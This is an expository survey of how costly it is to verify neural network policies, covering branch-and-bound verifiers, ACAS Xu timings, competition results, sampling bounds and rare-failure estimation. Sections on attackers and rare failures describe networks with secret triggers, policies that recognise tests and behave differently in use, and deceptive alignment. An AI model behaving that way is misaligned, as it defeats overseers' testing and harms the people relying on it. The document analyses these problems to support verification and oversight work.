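Most complete verifiers for neural networks use *branch and bound*. The verifier takes a region of inputs and computes a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value before ReLU is applied. If both limits are positive, the unit is active throughout the region, and if both are negative, it is inactive throughout. In either case, the verifier can replace the unit with a linear formula. If the lower limit is negative and the upper limit is positive, the unit is *undecided*.

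The verifier stops if the resulting limits on the output are tight enough to prove the specification. Otherwise, it picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into one branch where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. It computes new limits in each branch, and the extra constraint often decides other units. A branch is finished when its limits prove the specification or when no input satisfies its constraints. If the verifier finds an input that breaks the specification, it reports it as a counterexample.

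For example, a network might take a number x between −1 and 1 and output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits only proves that the output is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits on whether the first unit is active. If x is at least 0, the second unit is inactive and the output is x. If x is below 0, the first unit is inactive and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the verifier doesn't need to split on the second unit.

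Better limits make even that split unnecessary. Adding the separate limits ignores that both units depend on the same x. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes methods that account for this dependence by expressing each limit as a linear function of the input. If a unit's total z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. These limits sum to 1, so the verifier can approve the network immediately.

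The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes limits of this kind and adjusts their slopes to tighten them. It also builds each branch's constraints into the same calculation, so it doesn't need a separate linear program for every branch. A graphics processor (GPU) can then handle thousands of branches at once.

If k units are undecided at the start, there are at most 2^k branches, however many units the network has. A network with a million units needs at most about a million branches if only 20 of them are undecided. This bound doesn't reduce the number of branches for the networks in the hardness proofs. In Soltanalian's translation of 3-SAT, every unit is undecided at the start, so k equals N.

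The value of k depends on the size of the input region, the tightness of the limits, and how the network is written. Suppose a unit's total z always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is active and passes on z. The formula 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same number but uses two undecided units. A tool called Relusplitter exploits this by turning decided units into undecided ones, which makes a property harder to verify even though the network still computes the same function.

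### Collision avoidance with 300 units

The best-known real policy that researchers have verified is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original policy was a table of more than 2 GB, too large for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced it with 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers describing the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

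Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2^300 activation patterns. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, avoids splitting units into active and inactive cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method by letting a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function and then repairing them, and it splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. They often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to decide all the others.

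| Requirement | Result | Average time per network | Average splits per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (first version) | Proved for 42 networks | 11 minutes | 1,240 |
| The same (second version) | Proved for 42 networks | 5 minutes | 570 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when a slower intruder is far away | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 2.7 hours | 37,131 |
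| "Strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" after "weak left", with large vertical separation | Counterexample in 1 network | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| Consistent advice in another region of inputs | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| Never a strong turn, with large vertical separation | Timed out on 1 network | – | – |

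Even the 50-hour proof needed only about 2^19 splits, partly because the networks have only five inputs. The bound of Froese, Grillo and colleagues on the number of flat pieces is about 10^51 for this architecture, far below 2^300. But 10^51 pieces are still far too many to search one by one, so Reluplex must have ruled out huge numbers at a time.

All 45 networks have the same number of units, so the difference between five minutes and 50 hours can't be due to N. A test on a single network shows the effect of the input region more directly. Katz and colleagues chose a point and checked whether the network's advice stayed the same when each input moved by up to δ.

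| δ | Time to prove that the advice doesn't change |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

Making δ ten times larger multiplied the time by about 2,400, probably mostly because a larger region leaves more units undecided. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved that small regions are no easier than large ones in the worst case. But they used networks in which every hidden unit switches exactly at the centre of the region, so it stays undecided however small the region becomes. There is no particular reason for a trained network to have this property.

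Reluplex still failed on stricter requirements. One is *global robustness*, which means that a small change to any input never changes the outputs much. Checking it requires two copies of the network, and so twice as many ReLUs, over the whole range of inputs, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks. They also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that rounding errors mean soundness isn't guaranteed. The lower bounds apply to verifiers that are always right, so these timings are for a slightly easier task.

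The choice of algorithm also mattered a great deal. Of four general-purpose logic solvers tested on eight simple properties, two solved none within four hours and two solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, but it timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams entered and the main track had 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won by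 settling 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. The remaining 209 problems include timeouts, errors and inconclusive answers, so at most about 6% timed out. Time limits averaged 141 seconds per problem.

The largest network in the track, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about half a million times as many as the smallest trained network, which has 275. ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, but each property now has a time limit of 116 seconds, which is less than Reluplex needed for most of them in 2017.

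This is good evidence that many trained networks are far easier to verify than the worst case, but the 94% figure isn't based on a random sample of the policies people use. Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, and nearly a third of the problems come from a benchmark of small text classifiers with 128 hidden units. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier that takes this list as input. However, the designers of some image benchmarks removed problems that a simple method could solve, which lowers the share that verifiers settle.

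The specifications are also quite narrow. Most of the image benchmarks test whether small changes to one picture can change the network's answer, so a proof covers only that picture and small variations of it. For VGG-16, some properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and their special structure allows fast verification algorithms. Vision transformers are so much harder to verify that another benchmark uses versions with fewer layers and attention heads, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

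One entrant, SuperSimple, never splits a unit, so its results can be used to estimate how often branching is needed. It searches for a counterexample, tries to prove the property with linear limits, and stops if neither works. It still settled 1,551 problems, or 46%, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may explain some of the difference, but many of the remaining proofs probably needed branching or similar techniques.

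The competition's results can't be used to measure how the computation needed for verification grows from year to year, because the benchmarks, time limits and tools all change. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks for tracking progress. The tools can also improve quickly. Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, came second with 3,108 problems settled. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

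### More processors

Larger networks can also make the verifier run out of memory before it starts branching. To compute linear limits, it must store the network's weights and other tables of similar size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large AI models to split this data between two GPUs.

The first technique, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the tables. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, it reduced the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. But in deeper networks it had to use cruder limits for some units. In one six-layer network, the limits on the output differed from the originals by more than 700, which makes them useless for most specifications. The second technique stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer only when the verifier needs it. This reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and gave exactly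 the same limits as a single GPU. With this technique, the verifier completed a proof for a large image classifier from the 2024 competition.

These techniques let verifiers handle larger networks, but they don't reduce the number of branches. Verifiers can also divide the branches among many processors, but if each additional undecided unit doubles the number of branches, a thousand processors offset only about ten additional units. Substantial progress on hard problems has to come from tighter limits and better choices of where to split.

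### Policies designed to be checked

A designer who can't verify a finished policy may be able to build a different one that is easier to verify. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues recommended that developers make verification part of the design process and aim for AI systems that are *correct by construction*. They also suggested replacing a learned component with a simpler mathematical model in the proof. If the model allows everything the component can do, a proof about the model also holds for the component.

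Training can also make a network easier to verify. *Certified training* does this by adding a penalty when the computed limits on the network's output are too wide to guarantee the right answer, but the resulting networks are often less accurate. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, image classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value were right about 84% of the time, compared with 57% for networks of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255.

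Another option is to train a large network and copy its behaviour into a much simpler policy, a process called *distillation*. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced roughly 40,000 simple policies this way, including decision trees, linear rules and small networks. Some could play the video game Pong as well as required, or control a simulated running robot. But none could solve Seaquest, a game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe. Distillation also helps only if the developer deploys the simple policy, because a proof about the copy doesn't cover the original.

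So designers can often reduce the computation needed for verification by accepting a less capable policy. This supports the view that real policies can be easy to check, but it doesn't show that the most capable ones will be. If competition rewards accuracy, developers may choose the networks that are harder to verify.

### Cost measured against size

Few researchers have measured how verification time changes with the size of trained networks. The 2026 competition report gives one of the clearest comparisons. It covers trained ordinary and wider versions of the same image classifier, with α,β-CROWN run on 10,000 properties for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds.

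| Training data and allowed change per pixel value | Timeouts, ordinary network | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

The wider network timed out about twice as often in the first case, almost equally often in the second, and 1.7 times as often in the third. Size clearly isn't the only factor. The comparison also can't distinguish exponential from polynomial growth, because curves of both kinds can pass through any two rising points.

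Kohler and colleagues compared four sizes of network on a range of control tasks and games. For each task they generated 500 random queries. Each query specified a region of states and a set of actions, and the verifier checked whether the policy could choose any of those actions in that region. They timed only the queries where the verifier proved that it could not. They found that larger policies took longer to verify and concluded that the time grows exponentially with size.

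The data don't establish that the growth is exponential. The networks ranged only from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 units, and the paper reports no statistical fit that compares exponential growth with alternatives. Suppose the sizes correspond to 4, 8, 16 and 32 hidden units and the verification time rises by a factor of 512 from the smallest to the largest. Both cubic and exponential growth would fit that rise, and the two curves would differ by at most a factor of about 4.4 at the two sizes in between. Verification times for random queries can easily vary by more than that.

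Kohler and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Pablo Barceló and colleagues for the claim that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of parameters. That paper proves something weaker. For example, it shows that deciding whether a limited number of changes to the input can alter a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, which alone doesn't imply exponential growth.

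Better data exists for ordinary software that people verify by hand. In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues published a study of proofs from several large projects, including seL4, an operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof of correctness. They found that proof length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved.

Quadratic growth is much slower than exponential growth, so verifying a large system is sometimes practical. But seL4's engineers designed it with verification in mind, and a study of finished proofs leaves out abandoned ones. The study also measured the size of the statement, which isn't the same as the size of a policy. A neural network lacks the comments, modules and intermediate goals that help people prove things about a program.

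### Random noise in the weights

Perhaps trained networks are easier to verify because hard networks depend on weights with very precise values. The linear programs that are hard for the simplex method depend on precise values in the same way. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2004 that adding a little random noise to any linear program lets a version of the simplex method solve it in polynomial time on average. If this kind of argument, called *smoothed analysis*, worked for neural networks, a small random change to every weight would make even the worst network easy to verify.

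Soltanalian proved that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier can have an average running time that is polynomial for every original network, even when small random noise is added to the network's weights and biases. In the theorem, the original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and each weight and bias receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, before rounding. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't contain NP, an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

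The proof applies the construction with four ReLUs per clause to a special set of 3-SAT formulas, in which either some setting satisfies all m clauses or every setting leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. The network's maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of at least m/60 on either side.

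Adding clauses increases the total effect of the noise and the margin at the same rate. With m clauses at this noise level, the noise changes the output by less than 0.015m on average, while the margin is about 0.0167m. Large deviations from this average become less likely as m grows, so the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore also solve the original logic problem.

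Noise can still break puzzles that depend on a single clause. Soltanalian compared networks in which the margin grows with the number of clauses with networks in which it stays fixed. As the networks grew from 32 to 4,096 ReLUs, the noise level at which the proof's bound could guarantee the right answer half of the time stayed at about 0.0011 with a growing margin, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 with a fixed one.

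The theorem rules out one general explanation for why real networks might be easy to verify, but it doesn't show that they are hard, because the original network is still the worst case and only the noise added to it is random. Soltanalian notes that fast verification may still be possible for networks with few inputs, few undecided units or special architectures, or when training has left comfortable margins. Anyone who wants to rely on trained networks being easy to verify has to show that training gives them a property of this kind. The theorem also rules out only polynomial-time verification and doesn't give an exponential lower bound.

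Experience with honestly trained networks provides little reassurance about a network that an untrustworthy developer may have tampered with. Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that people can build networks with faults that no efficient test will find.

### How to test for exponential growth

A convincing experiment would need trained policies of widely varying sizes, with several networks of each size trained on the same task to roughly the same accuracy. Researchers would check them all against the same specification and over the same input region, since the ACAS Xu results show that changing the region can multiply the verification time by thousands.

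Researchers measuring this growth would have to decide which kind of size to vary. If only the width grows, while the depth and the number of inputs stay fixed, the algorithm of Froese, Grillo and colleagues runs in polynomial time. The exponent is enormous for a network that reads images, so measurements at practical sizes might still look exponential. A test for exponential growth in N would have to increase the number of inputs or layers as well, for example by giving an image classifier higher-resolution pictures.

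The sizes also need to be far enough apart. Suppose verification takes one second for a network with 1,000 ReLUs and 16 seconds for one with 2,000. At least three kinds of growth fit those measurements.

| ReLUs (N) | Polynomial (N^4) | Exponent proportional to √N | Exponential (doubles every 250 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| 2,000 | 16 seconds | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
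| 4,000 | 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 8,000 | 68 minutes | 2.4 days | 8.5 years |

Many runs on the largest networks will time out. If a run stops after 1,000 seconds, its true time is unknown but longer than that. Leaving these runs out, or recording each as exactly 1,000 seconds, makes growth look slower than it is. Researchers should instead treat them as *censored* data, which standard statistical methods can include in a fit. Proofs and counterexamples also need separate curves, since a lucky guess can find a counterexample in moments.

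Running several verifiers would help to separate the difficulty of the networks from the weaknesses of any one program. The researchers could take the fastest time for each problem, fit the competing curves to the times for the smaller networks, and see which curve best predicts the times for the larger ones.

Recording k, the number of undecided units, at every size would also be useful. If k stays nearly constant as trained networks grow, branch and bound can remain practical even for very large ones. If k is a fixed share of N and the time doubles with every few undecided units, those verifiers take time exponential in N. Measuring how k changes with N, and how the time changes with k, would help to explain why verification takes longer as networks grow and whether a different way of training could slow that growth.

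## The view that rare failures can be tolerated: sampling and estimation

Most of the lower bounds above apply to verifiers that must catch every failure, however rare, which engineers seldom require. If a regulator will accept a policy that fails on one input in a million, a verifier can run the policy on random inputs and count the failures. The number of runs depends on the tolerance ε and not on the size of the policy, so the exponential growth disappears.

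### How many tests it takes

Suppose a policy fails on a share ε of the inputs it will meet in use. One random test misses these failures with probability 1 − ε, so k independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^k, which is slightly less than e^(−εk). Setting e^(−εk) equal to δ and solving for k gives

k = ln(1/δ) / ε.

If a policy passes this many tests without failure, the verifier can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below ε. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the verifier needs about 3/ε tests.

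| Tolerance (ε) | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99.9999% confidence | Time for 95% at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 300 | 1,400 | under a millisecond |
| 10^−6 | 3 million | 14 million | 3 seconds |
| 10^−9 | 3 billion | 14 billion | 50 minutes |
| 10^−12 | 3 trillion | 14 trillion | 35 days |

The formula contains neither the number of parameters N nor the number of input bits n. At a tolerance of one in a million, the valve controller with 300 sensors needs 3 million tests instead of 2 × 10^90. Only the time for each test grows with N. Raising the confidence adds few tests, but dividing the tolerance ε by a thousand multiplies the number of tests by a thousand.

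The 95% describes the test, not the policy. A policy with a failure rate of ε or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. A developer who submits 20 versions, each with a failure rate of exactly ε, should expect about one to pass.

### Few failures and exact counts

A test that allows no failures separates policies that never fail from policies that fail at a rate of at least ε. A policy with a failure rate between zero and ε may pass or be rejected. If the test samples 3 million inputs, a policy that fails on one in ten million inputs has a 26% chance of being rejected. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy must fail on fewer than about one in 58 million.

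More tests narrow this gap. It takes about 31 million tests to tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in two million, with a 5% chance of error either way. But the number of tests grows with the inverse square of the relative difference between the rates, so sampling can't close the gap. In the hard cases built from Yao's policy, the verdict depends on a single failure among 2^51 inputs. Random sampling would need about 5 × 10^22 tests to detect that difference, over 20 million times as many as there are inputs. Deciding exactly whether the failure rate exceeds ε is still a hard counting problem.

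Sampling also doesn't help in estimating a very small failure rate. In the worst case, the task is hard even for a verifier that can read the weights. A method that always estimated the rate to within a factor of two could determine whether the controller built from a 3-SAT formula ever fails, and so could solve 3-SAT.

### Tests that don't resemble use

The formula assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs the policy will meet in use. If some inputs are up to 1,000 times as common in use as in testing, a proven failure rate of at most one in a million in testing guarantees only a rate of at most one in a thousand in use. If the tests could never have included some input, such as snow for a car tested only in summer, they don't show how the policy will handle it.

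The tests must also be independent. A million camera frames from one drive show the same road and weather, so they provide far less evidence than a million frames from separate drives. When a policy acts repeatedly, its choices affect its later inputs, so each test should be a complete run. If a run takes an hour, 3 billion runs take about 340,000 years of total running time.

Developers can reduce these problems by sampling from real use, testing unusual conditions more often than they occur, and repeating the tests when conditions change. These steps work for changes that someone has foreseen or can observe early.

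### Somebody who looks for the failures

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so random testing can miss the failures an attacker would cause. Suppose a network fails only when its input contains a secret 64-bit code. Its failure rate on random inputs is about 5 × 10^−20, so 3 billion random tests have less than one chance in a billion of finding the code. But anyone who knows the code can make the network fail every time.

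A policy can produce the same effect without an outside attacker. For example, if a system behaves well until it reads a date after its release, tests that use earlier dates will not reveal the problem. More generally, a system that can recognise tests can pass all of them and behave differently in use.

Auditors can respond by searching for bad inputs instead of waiting for them to come up, and developers can train the policy on the ones they find. This is worth doing, but a failed search doesn't give a statistical bound on the failure rate, as 3/ε random runs without a failure do. In the worst case, a black-box search for a single bad input needs about 2^n runs. The tolerance view is therefore most convincing for failures that nobody, including the policy, is trying to cause.

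### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety requirements are so strict that even 3/ε tests are too many to run. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10^−9 during a ten-hour mission. If the system reads ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 per mission, so it can fail on about one input in 3.6 × 10^14. Testers running one copy in real time would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

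Testing usually finds bugs, which programmers then fix. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement, using data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

They found that the expected wait falls to 1.3 years if a system receives only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. But they considered this exception of little use for real-time systems such as flight controls, which need many inputs a second and tend to use all the available computing power.

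Neural network policies may fit the exception better, because many copies can run in simulation, much faster than real time. Showing that a policy meets the aircraft requirement at 95% confidence takes about 10^15 independent test inputs. A thousand computers that each run a million tests a second would finish in under two weeks. But if the simulator misrepresents even one situation in a billion, no number of simulated tests can establish a failure rate of one in 10^14. Another program would also have to check every output, and its mistakes would have to be just as rare.

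A long record of safe operation is weaker evidence than people often assume. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that if someone initially considers every failure rate equally likely and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, they should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability.

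Very low failure rates can also add up to many failures. If people use a system 10^12 times, a failure rate of 10^−9 means about 1,000 failures. Suppose its developer wants at most a 1% chance of any failure across those uses. The rate must then be below 10^−14, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 × 10^14 tests, or 300 times as many as there will be uses. The number of tests doesn't grow exponentially with anything, but testing takes far more computation than using the system.

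Whether 1,000 failures are acceptable depends on their consequences. A developer can fix a translation program after its first serious mistakes, but may not get the chance to fix a system that could cause a catastrophe with a single failure.

### Bounds on reaching agreement

Another argument suggests that a large number of situations is a problem even when some error is acceptable. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some AI. They start with different beliefs about which of D possible states a task is in. For each of M objectives, they exchange messages until their estimates of the objective's average value differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Here ε is a difference between estimates, not a failure rate. Nayebi measures how much communication this takes.

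Nayebi proves that two agents with one objective can agree after a number of messages proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²). Since D can grow exponentially with the length of the input, the conversation may be impractically long. But this is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

The lower bound that Nayebi states for every possible protocol is proportional to MN² log(1/ε) bits and doesn't contain D. In the proof, each agent holds a private number and they all have to estimate the sum. For two agents to agree to within one part in a million, one has to send the other about 20 bits. (The factor N² comes from adding up this requirement over every pair. It seems too high, because the agents could pass a running total from one to the next and then send the result back, which takes a number of bits roughly proportional to N.)

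*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) adds a lower bound that grows linearly with D, but only for protocols that meet two conditions. Each bit of a message can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited amount, and the agents must reconcile their starting beliefs in a prescribed way before they discuss the objective. The bound multiplies D by the distance between those starting beliefs, so it doesn't depend on D if the agents start with the same beliefs. For two such agents, Scott Aaronson had already shown that about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however many states there are.

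Nayebi also gives a lower bound exponential in D for agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. The proof uses two agents whose beliefs differ by only about e^−D, so they need about e^D samples to detect the difference. This resembles the 3/ε rule with a tolerance that shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. Nayebi concludes that *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective, is inevitable in large state spaces. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that a limited number of samples will miss sufficiently rare states.

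These results don't measure the cost of verifying a fixed policy. Agents who agree about an objective's average value may all be wrong, and none of them has checked what a policy does. Two auditors who disagree about a policy's failure rate can run the same 3/ε tests, a number that doesn't depend on D. Nayebi's practical advice still applies to these auditors. Since tests can't cover every state, the auditors should concentrate on the states where failure would do the most harm.

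### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

A verifier that can read the weights might be able to estimate how often a policy fails before seeing it fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, on a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when this happens too rarely for random sampling to detect. They study it partly because a change in the distribution can make a rare failure much more common.

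"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares methods on small transformer language models, where the rare event is outputting a particular next token (a word or part of one). One method, *importance sampling*, oversamples inputs likely to cause the event, then corrects for the bias. Suppose a controller fails only if 20 sensors all read yes, and each independently does so half the time. It then fails on about one input in a million. If testers make each sensor read yes 90% of the time, about 12% of tests fail. Each failing input is now about 127,000 times as likely as in normal use, so dividing 12% by 127,000 recovers the true rate. A few hundred tests give a reasonable estimate.

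*Activation extrapolation* instead runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the rare event's probability. For example, if a policy fails when some internal number is more than six standard deviations above its average, and the number follows a bell curve, the failure rate is about 10^−9. A thousand runs are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation.

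Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in the experiments, and both beat ordinary sampling. But both can badly underestimate the danger. Importance sampling assumes that the search found every kind of failure, and extrapolation assumes that the tail follows the same pattern as ordinary inputs. A network with a secret trigger could violate both assumptions.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

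Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that has since made outperforming random sampling its main goal. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why. Developers could train a second system to detect catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that cause them, and train the policy not to produce them. To do this well, they would need to know how likely a catastrophe is on a given distribution of inputs, and random sampling is far too slow to estimate this if catastrophes are rare.

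The post gives an example of how understanding a network's structure could help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Random sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only about 3 million runs in total.

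The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they hold together on one input in 100 million, the true probability is 10 billion times higher than the estimate. Engineers used to make a similar argument for aircraft software that takes a vote among versions of a program written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could show by experiment that the versions fail independently when failures are so rare. The Alignment Research Center hopes to derive independence from the network's structure instead of assuming it.

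Its central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does in about the same time. The explanation may be as long as the network's list of parameters, and people needn't understand it. The algorithm must work by deduction from the network's structure. Without an explanation, an algorithm that finds that a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs can count those hundred but can't assume that the network behaves similarly on other inputs.

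The conjecture splits the input into two parts and requires good estimates for a randomly chosen value of the first part, because otherwise an explanation could just contain the answer. The guarantee holds only on average over these choices, so individual estimates can still be wrong.

This doesn't conflict with the hardness of 3-SAT, because the principle requires a method only to be as accurate as sampling. The Alignment Research Center reports that it has such a method for estimating the share of variable settings that satisfy a random logic formula. Such an estimate doesn't distinguish a formula with no solutions from one with very few. The hope is that a method matching sampling on every network will do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

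### Results for random networks

The clearest success so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied feedforward networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their algorithm never runs the network. It uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs, tracking averages, correlations and, for greater accuracy, measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

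One run of a network with n neurons in each layer takes about n² steps, so s samples take about s · n² steps. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only about s · n steps to match the accuracy of s samples, on average over random weights. The proof requires the number of layers to be fixed and s to grow at least as fast as n². It also covers only polynomial activation functions, but the algorithm worked on ReLU networks in experiments.

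At a width of 256, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers and by about 10 to 100 for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on rare events by changing the network's output to 1 when a final total exceeded 3 and to 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. With that much computation, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000, where ordinary sampling would need about 6 million runs to be as accurate. The algorithm beat the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the 1 in 5,700 limit for sampling.

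These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for real hardware.

### From random to trained networks

A verifier needs estimates for trained networks, and methods like this one are still far from producing them. In a random network, the values in each layer roughly follow a bell curve, so the algorithm can ignore most of the finer details. Training can make some of those details important, and the algorithm would then have to identify which ones to track. Wu and colleagues leave open whether any such method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the estimate must be very accurate.

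The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks, all with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The center would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match random sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters.

The Alignment Research Center argues that good estimates for the most advanced models would make it possible to catch *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks harmless on every training input but pursues other goals later. Random tests can't do this. The estimates would still depend on the chosen distribution of inputs, and they wouldn't prove that the failure rate is below ε.

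They would also depend on the explanation. The Alignment Research Center expects developers to build it during training, in about the time the training itself takes. The center's conjecture doesn't require the algorithm to check whether the explanation is true. That may be acceptable for developers who generate the explanation themselves, but a dishonest developer could give an auditor a false one. The center suggests that a version with checkable explanations would have to multiply the time allowed by the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the estimate could then take a billion times as long.

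## The view that whoever builds the policy should supply the proof

An overseer could refuse to approve any policy submitted without a proof that it is safe. It would then only have to check proofs, and many people can follow a proof that they could never have found. The builder would have to search for the proof, and could change the policy if it didn't find one.

### Finding a proof, writing it down and checking it

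The difficulty of a proof can be measured by the time to find it, its length, or the time to check it. A checker only confirms that each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length, while finding the proof can take far longer.

In branch and bound, when the verifier finishes a branch, it can record why the branch contains no bad input as a list of multipliers that combine the branch's inequalities into a contradiction. The checker only has to multiply and add to confirm it. For example, if a bad input would need x ≥ 1, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 2, adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 3, which contradicts the third.

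The full proof is the tree of splits with one such list at the end of every branch. Reluplex made about 550,000 splits in its 50-hour proof about ACAS Xu, so the full proof would have about 550,000 branches. A checker could skip the repairs and dead ends that took up much of the 50 hours, but it would still have to check every branch. If the number of branches doubles with each additional unit, checking takes exponential time too. The view therefore depends on whether safe policies have short proofs.

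### Safe policies without short proofs

An unsafe policy always has a short certificate, which is an input on which it fails. Exact verification of neural networks is coNP-complete, so if every safe network also had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that short proofs exist for every true statement of this kind exactly when NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two classes are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ. A proof that they differ would also prove that P ≠ NP.

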